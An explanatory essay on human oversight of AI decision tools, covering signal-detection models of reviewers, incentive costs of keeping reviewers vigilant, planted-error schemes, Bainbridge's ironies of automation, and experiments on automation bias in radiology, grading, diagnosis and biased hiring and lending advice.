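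The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For the overseer above, d′ is about 1.9. If the same person becomes more suspicious and catches 70% of errors, the standard model implies that their false-alarm rate rises to about 9%. With the improved system, almost 10% of final outputs would then be wrong. If they instead become much more reluctant to reject, they catch only about 27% of errors but wrongly reject only 0.6% of right outputs. The final error rate is then a little over 4%, which is about the lowest this person can achieve.

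The better the system, the more evidence an overseer should demand before overriding it. A sharp fall in overrides after an upgrade may be the correct response, and even an ideal overseer of a good system may catch a share of its errors that looks low to a regulator.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that the head-scan tool's errors are all missed bleeds, that the radiologist's false alarms all lead to unnecessary treatment, and that a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. With the 5% system, review then cuts the total harm by about 44%, though it slightly increases the number of errors. Signal detection theory can account for this because the best threshold depends on how harmful each outcome is, as well as on how common errors are. The best threshold also depends on the system's output. *Quantifying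 Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person aided by an alarm should ideally use two thresholds, requiring less evidence of a problem when the alarm has sounded than when it hasn't.

Catching an error is also easier than correcting it. If the overseer corrects only 80% of the errors they catch, the system with a 20% error rate ends up with 14.4% errors instead of 12.4%. The hit rate is also an average, and it may be lowest on the cases that matter most. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks, even where the AI was less accurate.

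Unfairness is harder to fit into this framework. Langer and colleagues include the choice of a fairness standard in their analysis, because without one, a reviewer's change to a shortlist can't be classed as a hit or a false alarm.

Most importantly, the formula treats h as a fixed property of the overseer. In practice, h depends on effort, and people have less reason to try when the system is nearly always right.

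### Why careful review gets more expensive

An employer usually can't see whether a reviewer has examined a case or just clicked "approve", so it may reward results instead. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reviewers need more and more pay to stay vigilant because they have to spend effort on outputs that are almost always correct.

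In a simplified version, a firm pays the reviewer a bonus for each case that ends with the right output. Inspecting a case takes time and effort worth c to the reviewer. Inspection changes the result only if the AI is wrong (probability p) and the reviewer catches the error (probability h), so it raises the chance of earning the bonus by ph. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if the bonus is at least c/(ph). With c = 1 and h = 0.8, the minimum bonus is 12.5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 125 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The firm would also pay this bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every case ends with the right output even without inspection.

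Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general form of the result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case, which becomes c/(ph) when the reviewer inspects either fully or not at all. Other rules based on final accuracy might be cheaper, but their cost must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p if workers are indifferent to risk. At that minimum rate, the cost would roughly double as p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, instead of rising tenfold. The proof considers a single payment rule that must work at every level of AI accuracy.

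The paradox depends on what the firm can reward. Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't be negative. A large fine for each wrong output would give reviewers the same incentive without a bonus for every right one, but few people would accept a job on those terms. The firm could also pay only for real errors that reviewers correct, which the theorem doesn't cover. That would cost little on average, but the firm would have to find out the truth about real cases, and a reviewer of the 1% system would be paid only about once every 125 cases.

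Hospitals don't usually pay radiologists for each correct reading, so the figures shouldn't be taken literally. The same trade-off can still arise because checking takes time. Other patients wait while a radiologist checks outputs that turn out to be right, and the better the tool, the harder that wait is to justify. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. That is a plausible reading of the model, but the model doesn't measure how strong those norms are.

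Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, a worker chooses whether to do a task or delegate it to AI, and how much effort to spend on verifying the result. The benefit of verifying is proportional to the AI's error rate. With the paper's default pay-offs, a worker of middling ability would verify enough to catch about 58% of the errors of an AI that is right 65% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same worker does best by not verifying at all. Workers in the model also delegate either every task or none, so a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from one to the other. The model assumes perfectly rational workers, so these results don't depend on automation bias.

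A firm might therefore prefer a worse system. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a model by economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which better AI can leave a firm worse off because employees try less hard. In some cases the firm does best to let employees decide even though the AI decides better, because being in charge motivates them to pay attention. This is a reason to choose a gate over a switch even when the person is not the better judge. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who tested the idea in a trial with recruiters, calls the loss of effort "falling asleep at the wheel", according to Harvard D3.

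### Planted errors as a remedy

Yin and colleagues propose a way to keep reviewers attentive without making the AI less accurate. The firm plants errors in a small share of cases, where it already knows the right answer, and pays reviewers a bonus for each planted case they answer correctly. Reviewers know the planting rate but not which cases are planted, so they have to check every case. Their gain from checking then depends on the planting rate, which the firm controls, instead of the AI's error rate.

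In the all-or-nothing version, inspection pays if the bonus is at least c divided by the planting rate times h. If the firm plants errors in 5% of cases, that is 1/(0.05 × 0.8) = 25, whatever the AI's accuracy. The firm also pays it rarely:

| AI's error rate | Bonus per right output | Average cost per case | Bonus per planted error corrected | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 12.25 | 25 | 1 |
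| 1% | 125 | 124.75 | 25 | 1 |

The figure of 25 depends on effort being all or nothing. In the paper's illustration, effort can take any value, and each extra bit is more burdensome than the last. A bonus of 16 would then be enough for reviewers to correct 80% of errors. That calculation doesn't include the AI's error rate either.

The firm also has to make the planted errors convincing, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and check nothing else. It can alter the AI's output, which is easy on a large scale, or reuse real errors corrected in the past, which are much harder to spot. The incentive can survive if reviewers merely suspect that some cases are planted. Yin and colleagues had data labelling in mind, where a planted error that slips through does no damage, but a hospital would have to make sure that a planted reading never reached a patient's record.

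Their experiments on survey and protein data suggest that the method could cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by 70% to 80%. But the workers in those experiments respond to pay exactly as the model assumes, so the savings are not evidence of how real reviewers behave.

The model also assumes that reviewers never reject a right output. This matters because planted errors make wrong outputs look more common than they are. With a 1% error rate and 5% planting, reviewers see a wrong output in about 6% of cases. If the overseer from the signal-detection example adopted the threshold that would be best at 6%, they would catch 30% of errors but wrongly reject 0.8% of right outputs, and the error rate among the real cases would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. Planted errors should also improve sensitivity by keeping people alert. This might well outweigh the effect of the changed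 threshold, but we can't tell from the theory by how much.

One precaution is to score false alarms as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, points out that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. A hospital could similarly include unusual scans that the tool had read correctly. Hit rates from small samples also need care. A radiologist who catches both of two planted errors has an observed hit rate of 100%, but the paper's standard correction would put it at 83%.

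### The ironies of automation

Engineers met many of these problems long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator ends up monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

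Both jobs are harder than they look. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic process may handle it like a beginner. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in seconds doesn't have that time.

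On monitoring, she cited vigilance research going back to Norman Mackworth's 1950 work as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

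The half-hour limit applies most directly to on-the-loop supervision, such as watching a dashboard of warehouse robots. A radiologist who reads one scan after another is always busy, though she may rarely see an error. Her difficulty is closer to another of Bainbridge's ironies, in which a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the results are broadly acceptable, and that if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it isn't clear which of them the operator should accept. This argument is strongest where the machine is better at everything, and weaker where the overseer knows something the system doesn't, such as that the patient had brain surgery last month.

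*The Institutional Window* (2026) models fading skills with a formula in which people learn when they are engaged with a case and the AI fails, and forget when they let the AI do the work. To keep their skill from declining, they must stay engaged in at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn and γ is how fast they forget. If φ is ten times γ, the minimum is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the AI, which would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. The minimum is lower if people also learn from checking correct outputs, but it still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from correct outputs as from failures.

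Bainbridge also objected to artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, a remedy that resembles planting errors, because she thought operators would stop trusting the computer. In a study she cited, operators with a computer aid made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers are told how many errors are planted. This should reduce the problem, but only if reviewers can distinguish the system's real accuracy from the accuracy they see all day.

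### Redesigning the screen and the job

Bainbridge thought better design and regular practice could help people oversee automatic systems. She suggested displays that show target values next to actual ones, machines that fail obviously instead of gradually, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She also suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

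More recently, Sterz and colleagues have similarly suggested letting the overseer slow down the system's output, or showing the output only after the overseer has formed a view of the case. Delaying the output in this way should reduce its influence on the overseer's judgment, though people tend to like such systems less. Sterz and colleagues also draw on the idea from work psychology that varied tasks, some autonomy and feedback on results make a job more motivating. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked part of AI oversight. Feedback seems especially important, since reviewers who never learn which of their overrides were right can't adjust their threshold for overriding the system.

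Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to these remedies and argue that training, procedures, design and further automation can each make the original problem worse. Bainbridge had already noted that if a display presents information so well that the operator doesn't have to think about it, the operator may learn less about the process and be less prepared when something unusual happens.

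A more radical change is to have people check only some cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people, together with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing up the cases this way rather than from showing people the prediction.

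The signal-detection formula shows why this could work. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them fall among the 200 cases in which it is least confident. The error rate in that group is 20%, well above the break-even point. The overseer from the earlier example would reduce those 40 errors to about 25. Adding the 10 errors in the other 800 cases gives a total of about 35, or 3.5%, compared with 5% without review and 5.35% if the same overseer reviewed everything. The overseer would also have only a fifth as many cases to read, and one in five would contain an error, which makes it easier to stay alert.

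The gain depends on whether the system's confidence predicts its errors. Nobody would see the 10 errors that it makes confidently, and if most of those affect one group, the policy would hide a bias that a human check was supposed to reveal. Article 22 of the GDPR would also prevent a bank from automating the refusals the system is confident about, unless an exception applied.

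## Laboratory experiments on catching an AI's errors

Laboratory researchers know which of the AI's outputs are wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch and how many they add.

### Beating the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. Many had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 results.

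To measure synergy, the researchers took the difference in performance between the pair and whichever partner did better alone, and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores. The result, Hedges' g, allows comparison across tasks as different as diagnosis and image sorting. A positive g means the pair beat both partners. The average g was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a task where accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would put the pair about 2.3 points below the better partner.

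The pairs did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64). An employer who compares staff with and without the software will therefore usually find that it helps, and may never check how well the software does alone.

The average hides very large differences between experiments, and the best predictor of the result was which partner was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

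| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Error rate, AI alone | Error rate, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 27% | 31% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 27% | 10% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding whether to overrule a system that can. Bainbridge had raised the same problem about process operators.

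Synergy can be too strict a test of human oversight. An overseer is there to reduce the AI's errors, so the pair has to beat the AI but not necessarily the person working alone. If the pair had classified 78% of the birds correctly, review would have cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 22%, but the experiment would still count as negative synergy because people alone scored 81%. That would be a reason to drop the AI, not to criticize the overseers. The two tests differ only where the person is better than the AI. The figure of −0.54 is for cases where the AI was better, so it fails both tests, and people on average made the AI's results worse.

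That second group of tasks has probably grown. The experiments were all published before July 2023, and AI now matches or beats specialists in more fields, including parts of medical diagnosis. There may still be good reasons to keep a person involved, such as a legal duty or a kind of harm that the accuracy score doesn't measure. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, and note that comparing the person and AI together with the person alone makes sense where full automation isn't an option.

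In more than 95% of the human-AI systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave the person and the AI the parts each did best. Those experiments showed a small positive effect (g = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

### People who never learn whether they were right

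In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these experiments made people look worse than they are. They checked what chance to learn participants had in each of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told whether their answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants this *outcome feedback* in any condition.

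Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). The estimate for explanations with feedback was positive (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48), but its interval includes zero and it is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

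Explanations and feedback on outcomes might work together because the outcomes can show a user which explanations to distrust. A radiologist who reads the head-scan tool's explanations for a month, and also learns how each patient turned out, can discover that its remarks about calcium deposits tend to accompany false alarms, whereas without the outcomes every explanation sounds reasonable.

None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so researchers who chose to give feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result held each time, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences. The benefit of feedback could also be larger than estimated, because most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, which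 mixes early cases with those that came after people had learned something.

Jessica Hullman and colleagues, whom Berger and colleagues cite, raise a more basic objection. In some of the experiments, even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out the correct response from the information on the screen, so a low score reflects the task rather than bias.

An employer can't always supply feedback either. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. A radiologist may hear about a missed bleed only if the patient comes back to the same hospital. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback hinders learning, so the positive estimate probably applies best to work where people soon find out whether a decision was right.

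### Teachers and the harsh mark

Most of the pooled experiments measure how well the human-AI pair did overall. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead asked whether professionals treat the same mistake differently when they think an AI made it.

The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The work had five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which 5 was harsh because the fair mark was 8. The others saw work with only one correct answer, for which 5 was lenient because the fair mark was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the proposed mark and half that an AI had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

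A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would be three points off. On average, teachers were 1.38 points off when they believed the mark came from a colleague and 1.58 when they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the estimated difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error when teachers believed the mark came from a colleague. With the lenient mark, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

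The 22% amounts to less than a third of a point on a ten-point scale, though it is the figure that has attracted attention. I think the other figure is more worrying for anyone who relies on expert review.

Teachers corrected only about half of the error in the harsh mark, even when they thought a colleague had given it. They did so although the right and wrong answers were labelled for them.

The teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with experience. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou describes these groups as the most likely to defer to a harsh AI mark. The published paper states this more cautiously because the intervals for some of the groups overlap.

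Megalokonomou argues that harshness matters because people take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. The paper's statistical analysis partly supports this, since teachers who rated the grader's ability more highly also corrected the harsh mark less. But the teachers gave these ratings after entering their marks, and in both scenarios they rated the human grader's ability above the AI's. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it or rule it out.

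An AI label can also make people more sceptical of an opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed mammograms after a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. This AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, which may have taught the second readers to doubt it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the second readers' better checking didn't make up for the AI's extra errors.

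### Doctors given wrong advice

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of AI error. Radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

When the AI missed the cancer, radiologists using it found 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% when they read unaided. When the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly dismissed 39% of the cases, compared with 21% unaided. The AI therefore made them much less accurate in the first group and apparently more accurate in the second. Eye tracking suggests that the missed cancers were worse because readers searched the image less thoroughly when no mark drew their attention. A false mark at least gives the reader a particular spot to examine and reject.

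The readers had little experience of working with AI, and all the advice came from one company's product. Still, the finding is directly relevant to the head-scan tool, where the dangerous error is also one that raises no alert.

Skill at the underlying task seems to help more in medicine than it did among the teachers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

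*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers shown false AI marks on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group made 30 ratings per condition, so the exact match is partly luck. The contrast with the teachers may come from the task, since any adult can count four correct answers out of five, but recognising a harmless bend in an artery takes years to learn.

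Doctors can also judge a case correctly despite an AI's error and still act on the error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees saw misleading AI risk estimates as they classified breast images and then chose how to manage each patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, which a hospital auditing only the classifications would have missed.

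*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 general physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

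The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice in three cases rather than harm from following bad advice.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the AI's verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers interpreted images, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the image regions it was based on, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points where the AI was wrong.

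The fall of 4.8 points is much smaller than the 32 points in the mammogram study, where the AI's output was available during the reading. The tasks and readers differ too much to attribute the whole difference to whether people answered before seeing the AI's output, but a smaller fall is what one would expect if answering first makes people less likely to be misled by the AI's errors.

People's tendency to stick with their own judgment preserves their wrong answers as well as their correct ones. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring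 and colleagues (2026) likewise found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so showing them the predictions brought no improvement on average.

*Beyond AI advice* tests a way around this stubbornness. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers reconstructed this procedure by combining the AI's answers with judgments people had already made without help, rather than running it live. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

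The procedure produced more right answers overall but was poor at catching the AI's mistakes, which matters more for an overseer. When the AI was right, the procedure was correct 10.4 percentage points more often than people with AI advice, but when the AI was wrong, the procedure was correct 11.9 points less often. Cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, and the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

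It also takes more work, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again.

### Explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI did together, although designers often hope that an explanation will expose a bad answer. Later experiments suggest this is partly because explanations can make people agree with the AI more, whether or not it is right.

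In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined two assessments, one from photographs and one from the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or not, so agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right.

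People still treated agreement between the two assessments as proof. When they could see it, they followed the advice more often, even when the advice was wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. The written explanations raised accuracy, but they also did so by making people follow the AI more.

A reviewer's accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the AI is right 75% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 70% of its outputs whether or not they are correct. The reviewer is then right 60% of the time and catches 30% of the AI's errors. If an explanation raises the share of outputs accepted to 80%, accuracy rises to 65%, but the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors. If a study reports only accuracy, the explanation will appear to have helped.

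In a real system, agreement between two sources often does indicate that the answer is right, so people who rely on it may be reasoning well. The finding that people made no use of disagreement carries over more easily to real systems. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling the user what a conflict implies about the system's reliability.

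The format of an explanation may also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how people responded to wrong AI suggestions about tutoring decisions. Written reasoning significantly increased the share who went along with the error. Highlighting the relevant passages did not, perhaps because it sends readers back to the evidence instead of giving them a ready-made argument. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's full reasoning after a misleading diagnosis did not undo the harm, but the estimate is extremely imprecise, so it is weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect.

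### Confidence displays

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had a better result with a different kind of signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, and inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light.

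 The ratings came from three other language models, each from a different family.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from a simple addition to the screen, though the interval is wide. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either one might have produced most of the gain. The score is also an average across all six cases, including three in which the advice was sound.

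The light is a second automated check, which may be why it did better than the usual display of a system's own confidence. But if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green on a wrong answer and gives the physician a second reason to accept it.

### Training, warnings and planted errors

The AI Act requires deployers to train their overseers, but these experiments barely test training. All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted mistakes still lowered their scores. People who take such a course can therefore still be misled by AI errors. Without a comparison group of untrained physicians, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

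*Warning people about the risk of AI error* comes closest to testing brief training. In it, 93% of the participants whom the researchers had warned about possible errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Noticing some errors is an easy standard to meet, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. Megalokonomou thinks that warnings are not enough, and that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. The teachers' study has led to a training programme along those lines, which its researchers are still developing.

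In most of these experiments, researchers inserted wrong marks, wrong diagnoses or altered ratings and counted how many of these planted errors people caught. They did this only to measure attention. None of the experiments tested whether regularly planting errors keeps reviewers alert to real ones.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without planted errors, telling the first group afterwards which planted errors they had missed, and comparing how many real errors each group caught over several weeks. They would also have to count each group's false alarms.

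### Short tasks and artificial error rates

The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than a product a hospital would buy. It was wrong in half of the cases for the physicians who received flawed advice, in 28 of 60 mammograms in Taib's study, and in 12 of the 40 mammograms that followed the opening run in Dratsch's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Researchers need these high error rates because a realistic rate would require thousands of cases to produce a few mistakes.

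About 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have cancer, according to an editorial by the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported. If an AI missed one cancer in five, a radiologist would encounter a cancer the AI had missed about once in every 1,250 mammograms, whereas Taib's readers encountered 14 in 60. Wolfe points out that people search differently when disease is rare, and miss more of it. Laboratory hit rates therefore probably overstate how often radiologists would catch these missed cancers in practice.

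The same artificial error rates exaggerate the total damage. In the 2025 trial, flawed advice in half of the cases lowered the average score by 14 points, or roughly 28 points per flawed case. If the advice were wrong in 2% of cases and did the same harm each time, the average would fall by about half a point, although the patients in those cases would be harmed just as much.

The short length of experiments is harder to correct for. Someone who reviews 30 cases in an afternoon doesn't get bored the way a clerk does after six months, or lose skills through disuse. They also don't learn the system's particular faults, knowledge that might make an experienced clerk a better overseer than a newcomer. The stakes are also low. The Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for taking part, and no student received the mark.

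Trust also builds up over months, and ten correct suggestions can only imitate that. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote the editorial on Taib's study, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

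## Experiments on correcting discriminatory advice

Discriminatory advice is harder to score than a medical reading. A missed bleed is an error whoever the patient is, so researchers can mark each reading of a scan right or wrong. But if a hiring system recommends Marco over Anna, the choice may be sensible in itself and may also be one of a thousand in which men did slightly better than they should have.

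A human reviewer helps if they notice the software's bias, correct it, and don't add biases of their own. Reviewers may do some of these but not others. A recruiter may see that the software favours men but leave its shortlist unchanged because the employer seems happy with it. Another may object to a fair shortlist only because it includes foreigners.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources (HR) or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). To give these professionals' decisions real consequences, the researchers first recruited more than 500 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four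 numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also decided how much they would pay back on a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300 after they received it.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. One version used age, education, income and an interview score. The other also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly.

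Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they picked people who had done many sums or repaid a lot. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the discriminatory AI, and a third had advice from the version without gender and nationality, which the researchers called fair. Both AIs graded each applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade.

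The researchers told one group that relying on its AI system could lead its members to discriminate by gender and nationality, and told the other that its system minimised the influence of both, so participants did not have to work out which system they had.

The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but participants followed the two equally, and neither very much. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an account from the unit that ran the study, says overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

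The HR professionals lost money by ignoring the discriminatory AI's advice. They chose people who averaged 60 correct sums, while the AI's choices averaged 65, according to the full report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). With the fair AI, the figures were 60 and 61. The researchers therefore interpreted the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fits the usual definition of algorithm aversion, but the gap in earnings probably overstates how good the AI's advice was, because the models rated the same applicants whose results they had been trained on.

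### A small pull in one direction

Advice that people mostly ignore can still change who gets hired, because a small but consistent influence adds up over thousands of choices. Without AI, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI, and choices shifted towards men and towards Germans when they used the discriminatory AI.

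The fair AI reduced gender bias, which had been against men. The two publications also differ on how far the discriminatory AI shifted this bias. According to the conference paper, it led to discrimination against women. The detailed results in the full report are more cautious. They show less discrimination against men overall, and a shift to bias against women among male professionals. In both publications, human review did not cancel out the AI's preference for men.

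The fair AI had less effect on discrimination by nationality. German professionals kept favouring German applicants even though the AI gave nationality no weight. This may be because the professionals cared more about nationality, which they had rated as more important than gender before they started choosing.

"Fair" is also used narrowly here, to mean that the model's inputs left out gender and nationality. The researchers removed both after a statistical correction couldn't protect them at the same time. Other inputs, such as income, can still carry information about gender, and experts at a follow-up workshop doubted that leaving out sensitive characteristics guarantees fairness. Removing them also lowered the lending model's measured accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

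### Preferences that people bring with them

Before they saw any applicants, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These stated preferences influenced their choices in all three conditions. The professionals' own characteristics also affected their choices in ways their stated preferences didn't account for, which Gaudeul and colleagues take as a sign of unconscious bias.

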